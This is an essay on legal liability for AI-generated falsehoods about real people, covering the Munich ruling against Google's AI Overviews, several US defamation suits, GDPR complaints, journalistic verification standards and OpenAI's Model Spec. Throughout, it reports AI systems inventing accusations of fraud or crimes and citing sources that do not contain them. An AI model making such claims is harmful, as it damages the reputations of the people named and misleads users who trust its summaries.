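On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that its AI writes from search results. It began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It connected the shop and its sister company, the publisher GeraMond, with two unrelated businesses, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

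The two publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, so they complained again through the form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop making most of the statements. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The court examined the statements one by one, and the side that bore the burden of proof varied from statement to statement.

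The most important ruling concerned claims that the publishers demanded payment from customers who had already paid, kept changing names to avoid identification, failed to unlock digital content, and ignored letters. Because these claims could considerably damage a business, the court applied a principle from German criminal law, which punishes anyone who makes a disparaging factual claim about another person unless it is demonstrably true. This put the burden of proving the claims true on Google.

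Because the publishers had asked for interim relief, a quick provisional order, Google only had to make its case credible (*Glaubhaftmachung*), not fully prove it. Roughly, this means the judges must find a claim more likely than not to be true, and sworn statements can be enough. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts, some of which complained about unjustified payment reminders and poor service. The court said that individual reviews by unknown users could not establish that the claims were true. Google had also failed to show that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way.

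The court then treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings, because Google had the burden of proof and its evidence fell short. The court did not find that the publishers had answered every letter, and Google could try again with better evidence at a full trial.

The publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collection company. Many respectable businesses do, and the court didn't think the claim alone was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, but their sworn statement didn't mention debt collection.

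| What the AI Overviews said about the publishers | How the court decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid content and can't be reached | Google had to show truth, and anonymous reviews were not enough | Banned |
| They are connected with two other businesses | The publishers swore that they were not, and Google offered no real rebuttal | Banned |
| The shop bills people after telephone calls that never took place | The linked article was about someone else, and Google offered no other evidence | Banned |
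| They are known for dubious practices and lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion, but without a basis in true facts | Banned |
| They work with a debt collector | The publishers had to show falsity and did not | Allowed |

The judges classified "known for dubious practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or poorly argued. But they gave it little weight, partly because it relied on a false connection with other businesses. They also reasoned that it came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction, so Google was mainly pursuing its business rather than taking part in public debate. This is stricter than exempting opinions altogether.

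The publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and ran debt collection. LG München I refused to ban it, saying that neither Overview contained it. But the copy of the first Overview attached to the judgment ends by warning of a known scheme that does both. The judges may have thought the warning described the scheme and not the publishers, but they didn't explain.

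### Why the links did not excuse Google

Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites said. Under German law, a search engine usually has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. The law is lenient because the internet would be practically unusable without search engines, and they can't investigate every page they list.

The court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The AI had written the answer in its own words, arranged it under its own headings and added advice. Above all, it had made claims that were not in the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the two other businesses, and the source listed first, a law firm's warning, was not about the publishers.

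Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true. But speakers are normally still liable even if their audience could have discovered the mistake. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. An Overview likewise makes sense on its own, and the judges saw no warning in it that the content might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

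Google could also have checked the Overview. The company has no contact with the owners of the websites it lists and can't easily find out whether their pages are true, but the court considered it feasible for Google to compare its own summary with those pages, by automated means if necessary.

Such a comparison, which is close to what the provenance requirement calls for, would have exposed the invented connection and the misuse of the law firm's article. It might not have caught the claims about customer service. If some angry reviewers really had written that nobody answered their letters, those claims would have matched their source, and Google would still have lost. The court wanted evidence that the claims were true, and unverified reviews are weak evidence even when a summary reports them correctly.

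The judges left open whether a provider must check its summaries before anyone complains. They said one might consider limiting the duty to cases where the provider has received notice, but they didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, the standard the law applies to ordinary search results. Under that standard, victims would have nobody to sue over a false claim that took some effort to refute, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the claim and Google could wait until the falsity was obvious.

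By the time of the hearing, Google had stopped displaying the disputed texts, and newer Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the other business. The court still issued the order because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. Bernklau's experience with Copilot suggests this worry was realistic.

The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop a violation, although it generally does for damages. This partly explains the contrast with the American lawsuits, whose plaintiffs want money.

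Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to news agency reports cited in Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). No appeal ruling is known, and the order applies in the meantime. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice could consider the question only if the parties also went through a full lawsuit.

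The regional court in Hamburg had already reached a similar result in September 2025, when it issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok had written on the social network X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible because it had adopted the statement as its own. The claim was much milder than an accusation of fraud, but still damaging to a group that advertises its independence from the state. The law firm SKW Schwarz, comparing the Munich judgment with a second German decision on AI output, finds that the courts took different approaches but both started from the view that if readers understand the output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

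### What American courts have decided

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the only main American case in which a court has ruled after seeing evidence. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge granted summary judgment to OpenAI, finding that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT had accused of embezzlement, lost for several independent reasons.

One reason was that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist who had asked for the summary, would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link before describing the document. OpenAI's terms and the chatbot's interface contained warnings about errors. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

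Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes made things up. The judge thought that accepting this argument would make a provider liable for every error, however careful it had been. Even if OpenAI had been negligent, Walters was a public figure and had to prove actual malice, and nobody at OpenAI had known what ChatGPT was telling Riehl. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

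The judge's reasoning on negligence is convincing but limited. A company that has taken all reasonable precautions isn't negligent, but a future plaintiff could get further by identifying a specific precaution the company left out, such as comparing accusations with their sources. The Munich judges considered that check feasible, though an American court would still want evidence of what it costs and how well it works.

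In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has so far shown only that his case deserves a hearing. Judge Adams lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made between August and October 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of assault, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He also says that the sources the AI cited were invented. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

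Google asked the court to dismiss the case without hearing evidence, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. Google replied that he could hardly claim the AI's output was habitually false and then rely on these statements. Judge Adams wrote that the statements could be true and that she could not reject them before seeing evidence, but she did not find that they were true.

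Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. That standard is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what somebody was thinking. Under Delaware precedent, he must show that the people at Google who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Normally nobody at the company sees an answer before the user does, but a warning can alert employees to false claims. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came later. The judge doesn't yet know what the letters said, but if they listed the same accusations and the responsible employees read them and did nothing, Starbuck can begin to make a case for actual malice.

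Warnings are also central to *Keene v. Google*. James Keene's story became the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession. According to his complaint, Google's AI stated in May 2025 that Keene was serving a life sentence, and later added that it was for murdering three women. The AI appears to have given Keene the suspected killer's sentence. It cited Wikipedia as the source, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. An attributed report can therefore contain two falsehoods, one about the person and one about the source.

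In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed part of the case to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the ruling treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on a particular subject, so he too must prove actual malice. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and received a private apology, but that false Overviews about him kept appearing until late September 2026. None of this has been proven yet.

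Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google most resembles the Munich case. The company and four of its officers sued in Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google had the case moved to federal court, a step that did not decide liability. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* describes the central allegation: Google's Overview cited numerous sources for its claim that the state attorney general had sued the company, and none of them said so. If Wolf River can prove that, the links would help its case by showing that Google could have caught the error. Wolf River may also have an easier task than Starbuck or Keene. A solar company is not obviously a public figure, and if the court finds that Wolf River isn't one, proving negligence could be enough to recover its actual losses.

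### Does a disclaimer protect the provider?

AI companies commonly tell users that their systems can make mistakes. Google has relied on such notices in Delaware and Illinois. Mealey's reports in *Google* (2026) that the company told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of its disclaimers. This was almost certainly in the Keene case.

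| Case | Type of ruling | What happened to the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | Final judgment for OpenAI on the evidence | Helped OpenAI, together with other facts |
| *Campact v. xAI*, Hamburg, September 2025 | Interim order against xAI | Did not prevent the order |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich, May 2026 | Interim order against Google | Users' general knowledge that AI errs was no excuse |
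| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026 | Refusal to dismiss | Left until there is evidence |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois, September 2026 | Partial refusal to dismiss | Whether one appeared is in dispute |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | No ruling on liability known | Untested |

A disclaimer could help a provider show that readers didn't take the sentence as a statement of fact, or that the company was not reckless. OpenAI succeeded with both arguments, but only after an expert, whom Walters did not contradict, had explained what warnings users saw. Judge Adams had no evidence of how prominent Google's disclaimer was, what it said, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it. She also noted that under Delaware law a plaintiff need not prove that any reader believed the accusation.

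*Walters* supports disclaimers less than it first appears to, because Riehl had received a specific warning that ChatGPT could not read the document and had the means to check the answer himself. An employer can't tell from a general notice that "AI may include mistakes" which sentence about an applicant is wrong. A company also can't easily argue both that its product is useful for finding facts and that nobody would mistake its answers for facts. The Munich judges made much the same point about the links.

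A notice also does little to show that a company acted responsibly once it knows about a particular false claim. Suppose a woman sends a provider proof that she has never been to prison, and the next day its system repeats the claim that she has, under the same notice. The company now knows that this claim is false, but has warned readers only that errors are possible. No American court has decided such a case on the evidence, but *Starbuck* and *Keene* could both raise the issue.

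### The duty of accuracy in EU data protection law

People in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have another route outside defamation law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation that decides how to use personal data to keep the data accurate. Given what it uses the data for, the organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Under a separate duty of accountability, it must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. People can demand the correction of false data about themselves, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. The Munich publishers couldn't use the GDPR because it protects individuals, not companies.

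The duty of accountability puts a burden of proof on the provider before anyone sues. If a regulator asks what OpenAI does to keep statements about people accurate, OpenAI has to answer with evidence. It has to justify its methods, but it doesn't necessarily need evidence for each sentence. The words "every reasonable step" leave room for errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

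The level of accuracy the law requires also depends on what the model is used for. In a 2024 consultation, the UK's data protection regulator, which applies nearly identical rules, gave the example of a model that helps game designers invent storylines. Its output doesn't need to be accurate. A company can't rely on that example if its customers use its model to find out facts about people. In May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities wrote that users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers about individuals as accurate. It concluded that warning them about possible errors was helpful but did not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

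Some of the burden of proof may shift back to a person who demands a correction. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people in the investment business asked Google to remove links to critical articles from its search results. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that they had to show that the information was manifestly inaccurate. They needed only evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they didn't have to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google had no duty to look for evidence itself. That ruling concerned links to other people's articles. There is less reason to be so lenient with the provider if a chatbot's answer is the provider's own statement, as the Munich judges thought an AI Overview was, but the Court of Justice has not decided the point.

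The privacy organisation noyb has twice tried to enforce the duty of accuracy against OpenAI. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could block some answers about the person but could not correct the date inside the model. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and in March 2025 the Irish regulator said it was still handling the case. A wrong birthday harms hardly anyone, but a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime poses the same technical problem, because the model has no single entry that an engineer could edit.

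In March 2025, noyb filed the second complaint in Norway on Holmen's behalf. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results, and pay a fine. It argues that blocking the answer isn't enough if the false information remains inside the system, and that a small disclaimer doesn't make a false accusation lawful. Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision.

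## How do journalists verify a damaging claim, and can a model do the same?

In December 2005 a source told Michael Gillard, a British journalist, that a London detective was taking bribes. A private security firm supposedly paid the detective for confidential information about Moscow's attempts to extradite rich Russians living in Britain, some of whom were the firm's clients. The source thought the detective was either Sergeant Gary Flood, who worked in the police extradition unit, or Flood's brother, who was also a police officer. *The Times* printed the story in June 2006. The police later reported that they had found no evidence of corruption, and a judge accepted that Flood was innocent. Flood sued, and the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Flood v Times Newspapers Limited* (2012) records in unusual detail how the reporters worked.

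### From a tip to a printed accusation

Gillard spent the next three months meeting sources. He concluded that two of them, called A and B in the judgment, had no direct knowledge of any bribe. They had the story from a former insider at the security firm, so the three apparent witnesses were really one. News agencies have rules against this mistake. The Associated Press (AP)'s *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* normally requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, and calls for sources with direct knowledge. Reuters' *Standards & Values* permits a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation.

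The insider handed over a disc with the firm's accounts, which listed payments totalling £20,000 to someone codenamed "Noah". A document is usually better evidence than a memory, but only of what it records, and the accounts did not record who Noah was. The insider believed Noah was Flood but admitted that he did not know. Identity was therefore the weakest part of the story, as it had been on the first day, when the tip might have been about the brother.

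The reporters then tried to put the allegations to Flood. They went to his home in April 2006 without success, and the next day sent the details to the police press office to pass on to him. Published standards make this step nearly compulsory. AP's news values (2024) require a real effort to get a response from anyone a story shows in a bad light. Under *Section seven* (2021), the fairness code of the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom, a programme that alleges wrongdoing should normally give those concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". Asking is fair to the accused and also tests the story, because they may have a document or an explanation that refutes it.

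In Flood's case, the reporters' questions also changed what there was to report. The insider had taken the same allegations to the police in February, apparently without result. The reporters' approach led the police to open an investigation, search Flood's home and office, and move him out of the extradition unit. *The Times* then reported the investigation. It stemmed from the same insider's story, but a reader could easily have taken it for independent confirmation.

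Editors decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and newspapers usually have a lawyer read an accusation like this before printing it. Editors can disagree. *The Sunday Times*, where the investigation began, decided not to publish, and Gillard took the story to *The Times*.

The printed article claimed less than the original tip. *The Times* wrote that the police were investigating allegations, that the accounts showed payments to Noah, and that detectives had heard Noah "could be" an officer in the extradition unit. It didn't write that Flood had taken bribes, and it included denials from his lawyer and from a spokesman for the security firm's owner. Reuters asks for the same approach when it tells its journalists not to portray allegations as fact or treat charges as a sign of guilt.

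Reuters also promises prompt and clear corrections, a standard *The Times* failed to meet. In September 2007 it learned that the police had cleared Flood, but it left the article unchanged on its website. A judge eventually awarded him £60,000 for the uncorrected web version. The article had become misleading because the investigation it described was over, not because somebody had overlooked a mistake in it.

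### What journalists do on an ordinary day

In *The Elements of Journalism*, the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel wrote that the essence of journalism is "a discipline of verification". One method they recommend comes from Tom French, a newspaper reporter who printed out each story and ticked every statement with a coloured pencil once he had rechecked it. Few stories are checked this thoroughly, and Kovach and Rosenstiel wrote the book to call for better habits, not to describe existing ones.

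In 2013 the Canadian researcher Ivor Shapiro and three colleagues published interviews with 28 journalists about how they had checked particular stories. According to Poynter (2013), half had recently won an award, and the researchers chose the rest through a partly random selection of stories. Almost everyone asked sources to spell their own names, but other practices varied. Some brought indexed binders of documents, while others had printed statements on a single person's word. Some checked quotations against a recording only if they had a specific worry, such as a libel suit. The journalists seldom verified what sources said about their own lives.

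The researchers found that journalists check small, easy facts but often let a bigger, vaguer claim pass "unless it is defamatory". Shapiro told Hong (2013) that verification was really a "discipline of compromise". Rosenstiel told Poynter in response that this reinforced the argument of the book, which had also found that journalists want to be accurate but lack standard routines.

The study is small and relies on journalists' memories of their own diligence, as its authors admit. The self-reporting and the number of prizewinners in the sample probably make the profession look more careful than it is. The exception for defamatory claims is still encouraging, because it means journalists tend to concentrate their effort on damaging factual assertions. But a newspaper article may not have gone through every step in the handbook.

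The Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Higher stakes, more verification required* argues that daily news would be paralysed if reporters had to verify every statement by a named politician or union leader before printing it. They can report the statement first, but should check it afterwards. Attributed claims therefore need particular caution from a chatbot, because an article it retrieves on the day of publication may contain an accusation that no journalist has checked yet.

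### How courts turned good habits into legal tests

An English newspaper that couldn't prove an accusation true used to have little protection, however careful it had been. That changed in 1999, with the final ruling in a lawsuit that Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had brought over an article accusing him of lying to parliament. As 5RB's *Reynolds v Times Newspapers Ltd* explains, the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, recognised for the first time that the media could have a defence for publishing to the general public if the public had a right to know and the journalism was responsible. Lord Nicholls listed ten things for judges to consider:

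1. how serious the allegation is
2. how far the subject is a matter of public concern
3. who the source is, and whether they have direct knowledge, a grudge or a payment
4. what the publisher did to verify the information
5. the status of the information, for example whether a respected investigation has already covered it
6. how urgent the matter is
7. whether the publisher asked the accused for comment
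8. whether the article contained the gist of the accused's side
9. the tone, since a newspaper can raise questions without adopting an allegation as fact
10. the circumstances, including the timing

The newspaper lost that case, largely because its British edition had left out the explanation Reynolds gave to parliament. Lower courts then began to treat the list as ten tests that a publisher had to pass. The House of Lords corrected them in 2006, saying the points were factors to weigh, and the Court of Appeal repeated this in *Prince Radu of Hohenzollern v Houston & Anor*. Newspapers still found the judge's list useful. Newsquest, a publisher of local papers, recommended it to its journalists for any story alleging wrongdoing.

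*Flood* considered whether a newspaper reporting that somebody has accused a man of corruption must check that the accusation is well founded, or only that somebody made it. The Court of Appeal thought the reporters had done too little checking, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed and found for the newspaper over the printed article. The Supreme Court required more than proof that the accusation had been made, but less than proof of guilt. A journalist who reports grounds for suspicion must reasonably believe that those grounds exist, and can rely on trustworthy sources or, in some cases, on the fact that the police are investigating.

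Flood, an innocent man, therefore had no remedy for the printed article. The judges accepted this because they thought the public had a strong interest in possible police corruption.

Parliament replaced the Reynolds defence with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. Defendants must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Courts consider all the circumstances and allow for editorial judgement. The ten Reynolds factors are no longer the test, but a failure to check facts or ask for comment can still make the belief unreasonable.

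An AI provider would have trouble using this defence. Nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so nobody there has formed a belief about whether publishing it serves the public. The provider might argue that it reasonably believed that its general policy for answering questions about officials served the public. That argument would be stronger if the policy required evidence, but no English court is known to have ruled on it.

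Canada's Supreme Court created a similar defence in *Grant v. Torstar* in 2009. The *Toronto Star* had reported neighbours' suspicions that a businessman, Peter Grant, was using political connections to get approval for a golf course. The defence applies if the subject is of public interest and the publisher tried diligently to verify the allegation. The judges listed factors much like those in *Reynolds*, including whether the publisher sought the accused's side and reported it accurately. The defence covers anyone who publishes on matters of public interest in any medium. A chatbot's provider could in principle qualify, but it would have to show some diligence in verifying the claim.

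German courts have rules for *Verdachtsberichterstattung*, or suspicion reporting, which covers claims that nobody can yet prove or disprove. As LG Augsburg (2026), a regional court in Bavaria, summarises them, the publisher needs a minimum of evidence that the suspicion is true, and the report must not suggest that the accusation has already been proved. The publisher must normally ask the accused for a response before publication, and the subject must be serious enough to justify telling the public.

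In the Augsburg case, an animal welfare group posted an undercover video of a rabbit farm on social media. The video named a farmer and local politician as the managing director and implied that cruelty was routine. In February 2026 the court confirmed an interim order that stopped the group from identifying him and the farm in this way. It didn't decide whether the evidence was sufficient, because the report had failed on other grounds.

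The group posted the video without first asking the farmer for comment. A television reporter had asked him and his father, who answered that they knew of no mistreatment by their workers and did not tolerate it. That did not help the group, because its video left out their answer. Sending the farmer questions after publication did not help either. The video also generalised from individual scenes to the whole business, although the farmer did not appear in any of them. The public company register listed his father, not him, as managing director of the company responsible for immunising and bleeding the rabbits.

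The group argued that these rules were for the press and didn't apply to it because it was a charity. The court considered what the group had done, which was to investigate for months, edit the results into a professional film and publish it to more than 100,000 followers. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an AI system's answers as press. If it did, a provider could hardly meet the usual requirement to ask the subject of a claim for a response before publishing it.

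### Wikipedia's rule on living people

Wikipedia has had a working rule on damaging claims for about twenty years, although its volunteers don't telephone the accused either. In May 2005 an anonymous user wrote a false biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy. It said that he had briefly been "thought to have been directly involved" in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers, and that nothing was ever proven. The text stayed up for about four months, and other websites copied it. The man who wrote it later said it was a joke on a colleague.

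The sentence about the Kennedys doesn't say who suspected Seigenthaler, and nobody had. It sounds cautious because it reports a suspicion and adds that nobody proved it, but that wording is no protection when there is no one to attribute the suspicion to.

After Seigenthaler described the affair in *USA Today* in November 2005, English Wikipedia adopted a policy on biographies of living persons. Editors must remove contentious material about a living person without waiting for a discussion if it has no source or a poor one. Anyone who wants to put it back has the burden of proof and must show that it is properly sourced and meets the site's other rules, while the editor who removed it does not have to show that it is false. Wikipedia normally blocks people who keep reversing each other's edits, but not for removing clear violations of this policy.

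Accusations need stronger sources than other claims. When a public figure is accused of something, editors look for several reliable sources independent of the dispute, and leave the accusation out if they can't find them. If they do find them, they include the accusation even if the person dislikes it, describe it as an allegation, and report any denial. When the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime or was accused of one, unless a court has convicted them.

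Wikipedia has more than a million biographies of living people, and it requires their editors to find a reliable publisher that has already reported a claim. Editors don't have to establish the truth themselves. But volunteers usually enforce the rule after the text appears, so a lie in an article that few people read can survive for a long time.

Wikipedia's policy is stricter than the law. In June 2006 Flood was not a public figure, no court had convicted him, and the case against him came from one newspaper. *The Times* was entitled to print his name, but a Wikipedia editor following the policy would most likely have left it out.

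Wikipedia also differs from newsrooms in its use of documents. Reporters look for court files and public records, while Wikipedia tells its editors not to use them to support claims about living people. A judgment is better evidence of a conviction than an article about it, but a record often contains little more than a name, and an untrained reader can easily attach it to the wrong person. Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle shows that software can make the same mistake with an encyclopedia page. A sensible rule for an AI system might allow a court record as a source only if details other than the name, such as an age, an address or an employer, also match.

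### Which steps a model can copy

A model can do much of the desk work. Given the security firm's accounts, it could find every payment to Noah faster than a reporter could, and compare the dates with other documents. The hard part would be claiming no more than the accounts show. They support the sentence "The accounts record £20,000 in payments to someone called Noah", but not "The accounts show that Flood received £20,000". Software can compare a sentence with the passage it is based on, though it may not do so reliably.

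A model can't always tell whether sources are independent. If twelve websites report an accusation, it may be able to tell from shared phrases and credits that eleven of them rewrote one agency story, and should then count one source. But it has no such clues if nobody has published the sources' common origin. Gillard had to talk to people to learn that A and B depended on the insider. A model that read about the police investigation would probably have counted it as further support, without knowing that the reporters' own questions had prompted it.

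Models could easily copy Reuters' rule of trying to disprove a story as well as prove it. Before repeating that the police are investigating someone, the system can search for the person's name with "cleared", "acquitted" or "correction". This matters because users often ask about the accusation, and a search for a company's name and "scam", like the one in the Munich case, mostly finds pages about scams. In 2008, even a search for "cleared" might have missed Flood's exoneration, because *The Times* had not updated its article. An old report of an investigation with no known outcome is therefore weak evidence, and the answer should give its date.

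A language model is best suited to the step of matching the wording to the evidence, since that step consists of choosing words. It can write "police were investigating in June 2006" instead of "is corrupt". This becomes harder when someone asks the model to shorten the text. A ten-word summary of the *Times* article would tend to drop the denials and the word "allegations" first.

Confirming someone's identity often takes tools. A system connected to the German company register could have found that the farmer's father ran the company that bled the rabbits. Without access to the register, it would have had to rely on the video or leave out the father's job title.

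Other steps depend on people. Gillard's father spoke with the insider several times and wrote down how sure he was of each claim. The insider's motives also mattered, and a model usually sees only what a journalist has published about them, if anything. An editor can hold a story for a week. A provider can't have an editor and a lawyer read every answer, but it could have people review accusations that its system makes repeatedly or that someone has complained about. Barrett writes in *Standards around generative AI* that AP staff must treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", which puts it at the same stage as Gillard's first tip.

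A model can't ask the accused for comment within a live answer, because the user expects a reply in seconds and a fair request for comment gives a person hours or days. If a system could e-mail the accused, the message would reveal that someone was asking about them, which could be dangerous for an employee deciding whether to report a manager. Someone with a common name might also receive messages about crimes committed by strangers.

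A system that cannot ask the accused person for comment has partial substitutes. It can look for a published denial and include it, which at least gives the user the other side. It can also check whether a journalist sought a response, as shown by lines such as "his lawyer denied all the allegations" or "she did not respond to requests for comment", and rely on that work. For serious accusations that no court or regulator has ruled on, a provider could require at least one source that includes such a line. This rule would exclude many blog posts and forum threads, including some that are true, but the system could still report that someone has filed a lawsuit and what it alleges.

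Corrections are also harder for a provider than for a newspaper. *The Times* could have fixed Flood's problem by adding a sentence to one web page. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its provider would have to keep a record of the correction and make the system consult it whenever that person comes up.

### Librarian, gossip or referee?

Comparing a chatbot with a newspaper seems unfair when the chatbot only returns a list of links or quotes a passage exactly. It is then acting like a librarian, who accuses no one by handing a reader a libelous book and isn't expected to telephone the people named in it. The librarian comparison stops working when the system writes its own sentence, as the Munich court held about Google's summaries. A provider that wants to be treated like a librarian can design its system to show users what the court record or the newspaper says about a person,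 without adding its own verdict.

A chatbot resembles a gossip in that it talks to one person at a time in private, but it has a weaker claim to the leniency the law shows private individuals. The law expects less of them than of journalists. In *Economou v de Freitas* (2018), the English Court of Appeal upheld the public interest defence of a bereaved father who had spoken to the press about a prosecution, although he had not made the checks expected of a reporter. Germany's Constitutional Court decided in 1991 that ordinary people may generally rely on press reports that nobody has contradicted, because they can't investigate such matters themselves. The law is lenient because individuals have few resources and would otherwise be afraid to speak. A company that answers questions for millions of people has the resources to check more than a neighbour can. Listeners also know from experience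 how far to trust a particular gossip, which is harder with a chatbot because it may describe someone's career correctly and then invent a conviction in the next sentence.

A better comparison may be someone who writes a job reference. A reference is written on request, usually reaches one reader, and can ruin a person who never sees it. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance company had written that a former salesman, Graham Spring, was dishonest. The people responsible believed this but had not checked it properly. The House of Lords held that an employer who gives a reference owes the former employee a duty to take reasonable care over its accuracy. The writer must look at the evidence before calling someone dishonest, but doesn't always need a second source, a lawyer's approval or a request for comment.

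## What rules do AI developers set for claims about real people?

In their published rules, AI developers ask their models to be accurate, admit uncertainty and respect privacy. No major developer appears to have adopted a provenance requirement, under which a model would need a source document before making a damaging claim about a real person. A ban on false statements is not a substitute, because a model that is wrongly confident can't detect that it is breaking the ban, but it can be made to check whether it has a document.

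### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, describes "execution errors" in its October 2025 version, in which a model understands its task but carries it out badly (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples include a wrong dose of medicine and "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that might then spread on social media. The suggested remedies include trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, but they do not include having a source for the claim.

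In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This correctly puts silence above a false accusation, but it doesn't show how much worse the accusation is, and how confident a model should be before answering depends on that.

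Under its privacy rule, OpenAI told its models to withhold private or sensitive information even if it was available online. The models could share information about public figures if it was generally public and unlikely to do harm, such as an official's office telephone number but not a personal one. A rule like this should have stopped Copilot from giving out Bernklau's address. It would not have helped Holmen, because the invented murder story revealed nothing private about him, and real convictions are often public anyway.

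Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system-level rule. Users can explicitly switch off user-level rules. An implied request is enough to override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate also permits it to swear. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews the February 2025 version, in which avoiding factual errors was a user-level rule and expressing uncertainty was a guideline.

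Letting users override a default is reasonable when they bear the consequences of a mistake. Someone looking for a name for a café can tell the model to stop hedging. But if the same person gives that instruction and then asks about a neighbour's past, the neighbour has not agreed to it. A provenance requirement protects people outside the conversation, so OpenAI would have to place it at the root or system level. This conflicts with the company's general preference for keeping root rules few and making as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

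In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant to questions like "Why did the treasurer take bribes?", because a model that explains the motive also confirms that the treasurer took bribes.

The larger revision came on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision is meant to help models exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision groups the rules under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet this standard and still falsely report that a man went to prison, if it was certain that he had.

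Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice. One change could affect accusations: the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws. Defamation law is arguably one of those laws, but to follow it a model would have to work out which country's law applies, and sometimes whether its own developer was at fault, before making a claim about someone. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A model faces a difficult case when, for example, a good newspaper has printed an accusation that the accused denies.

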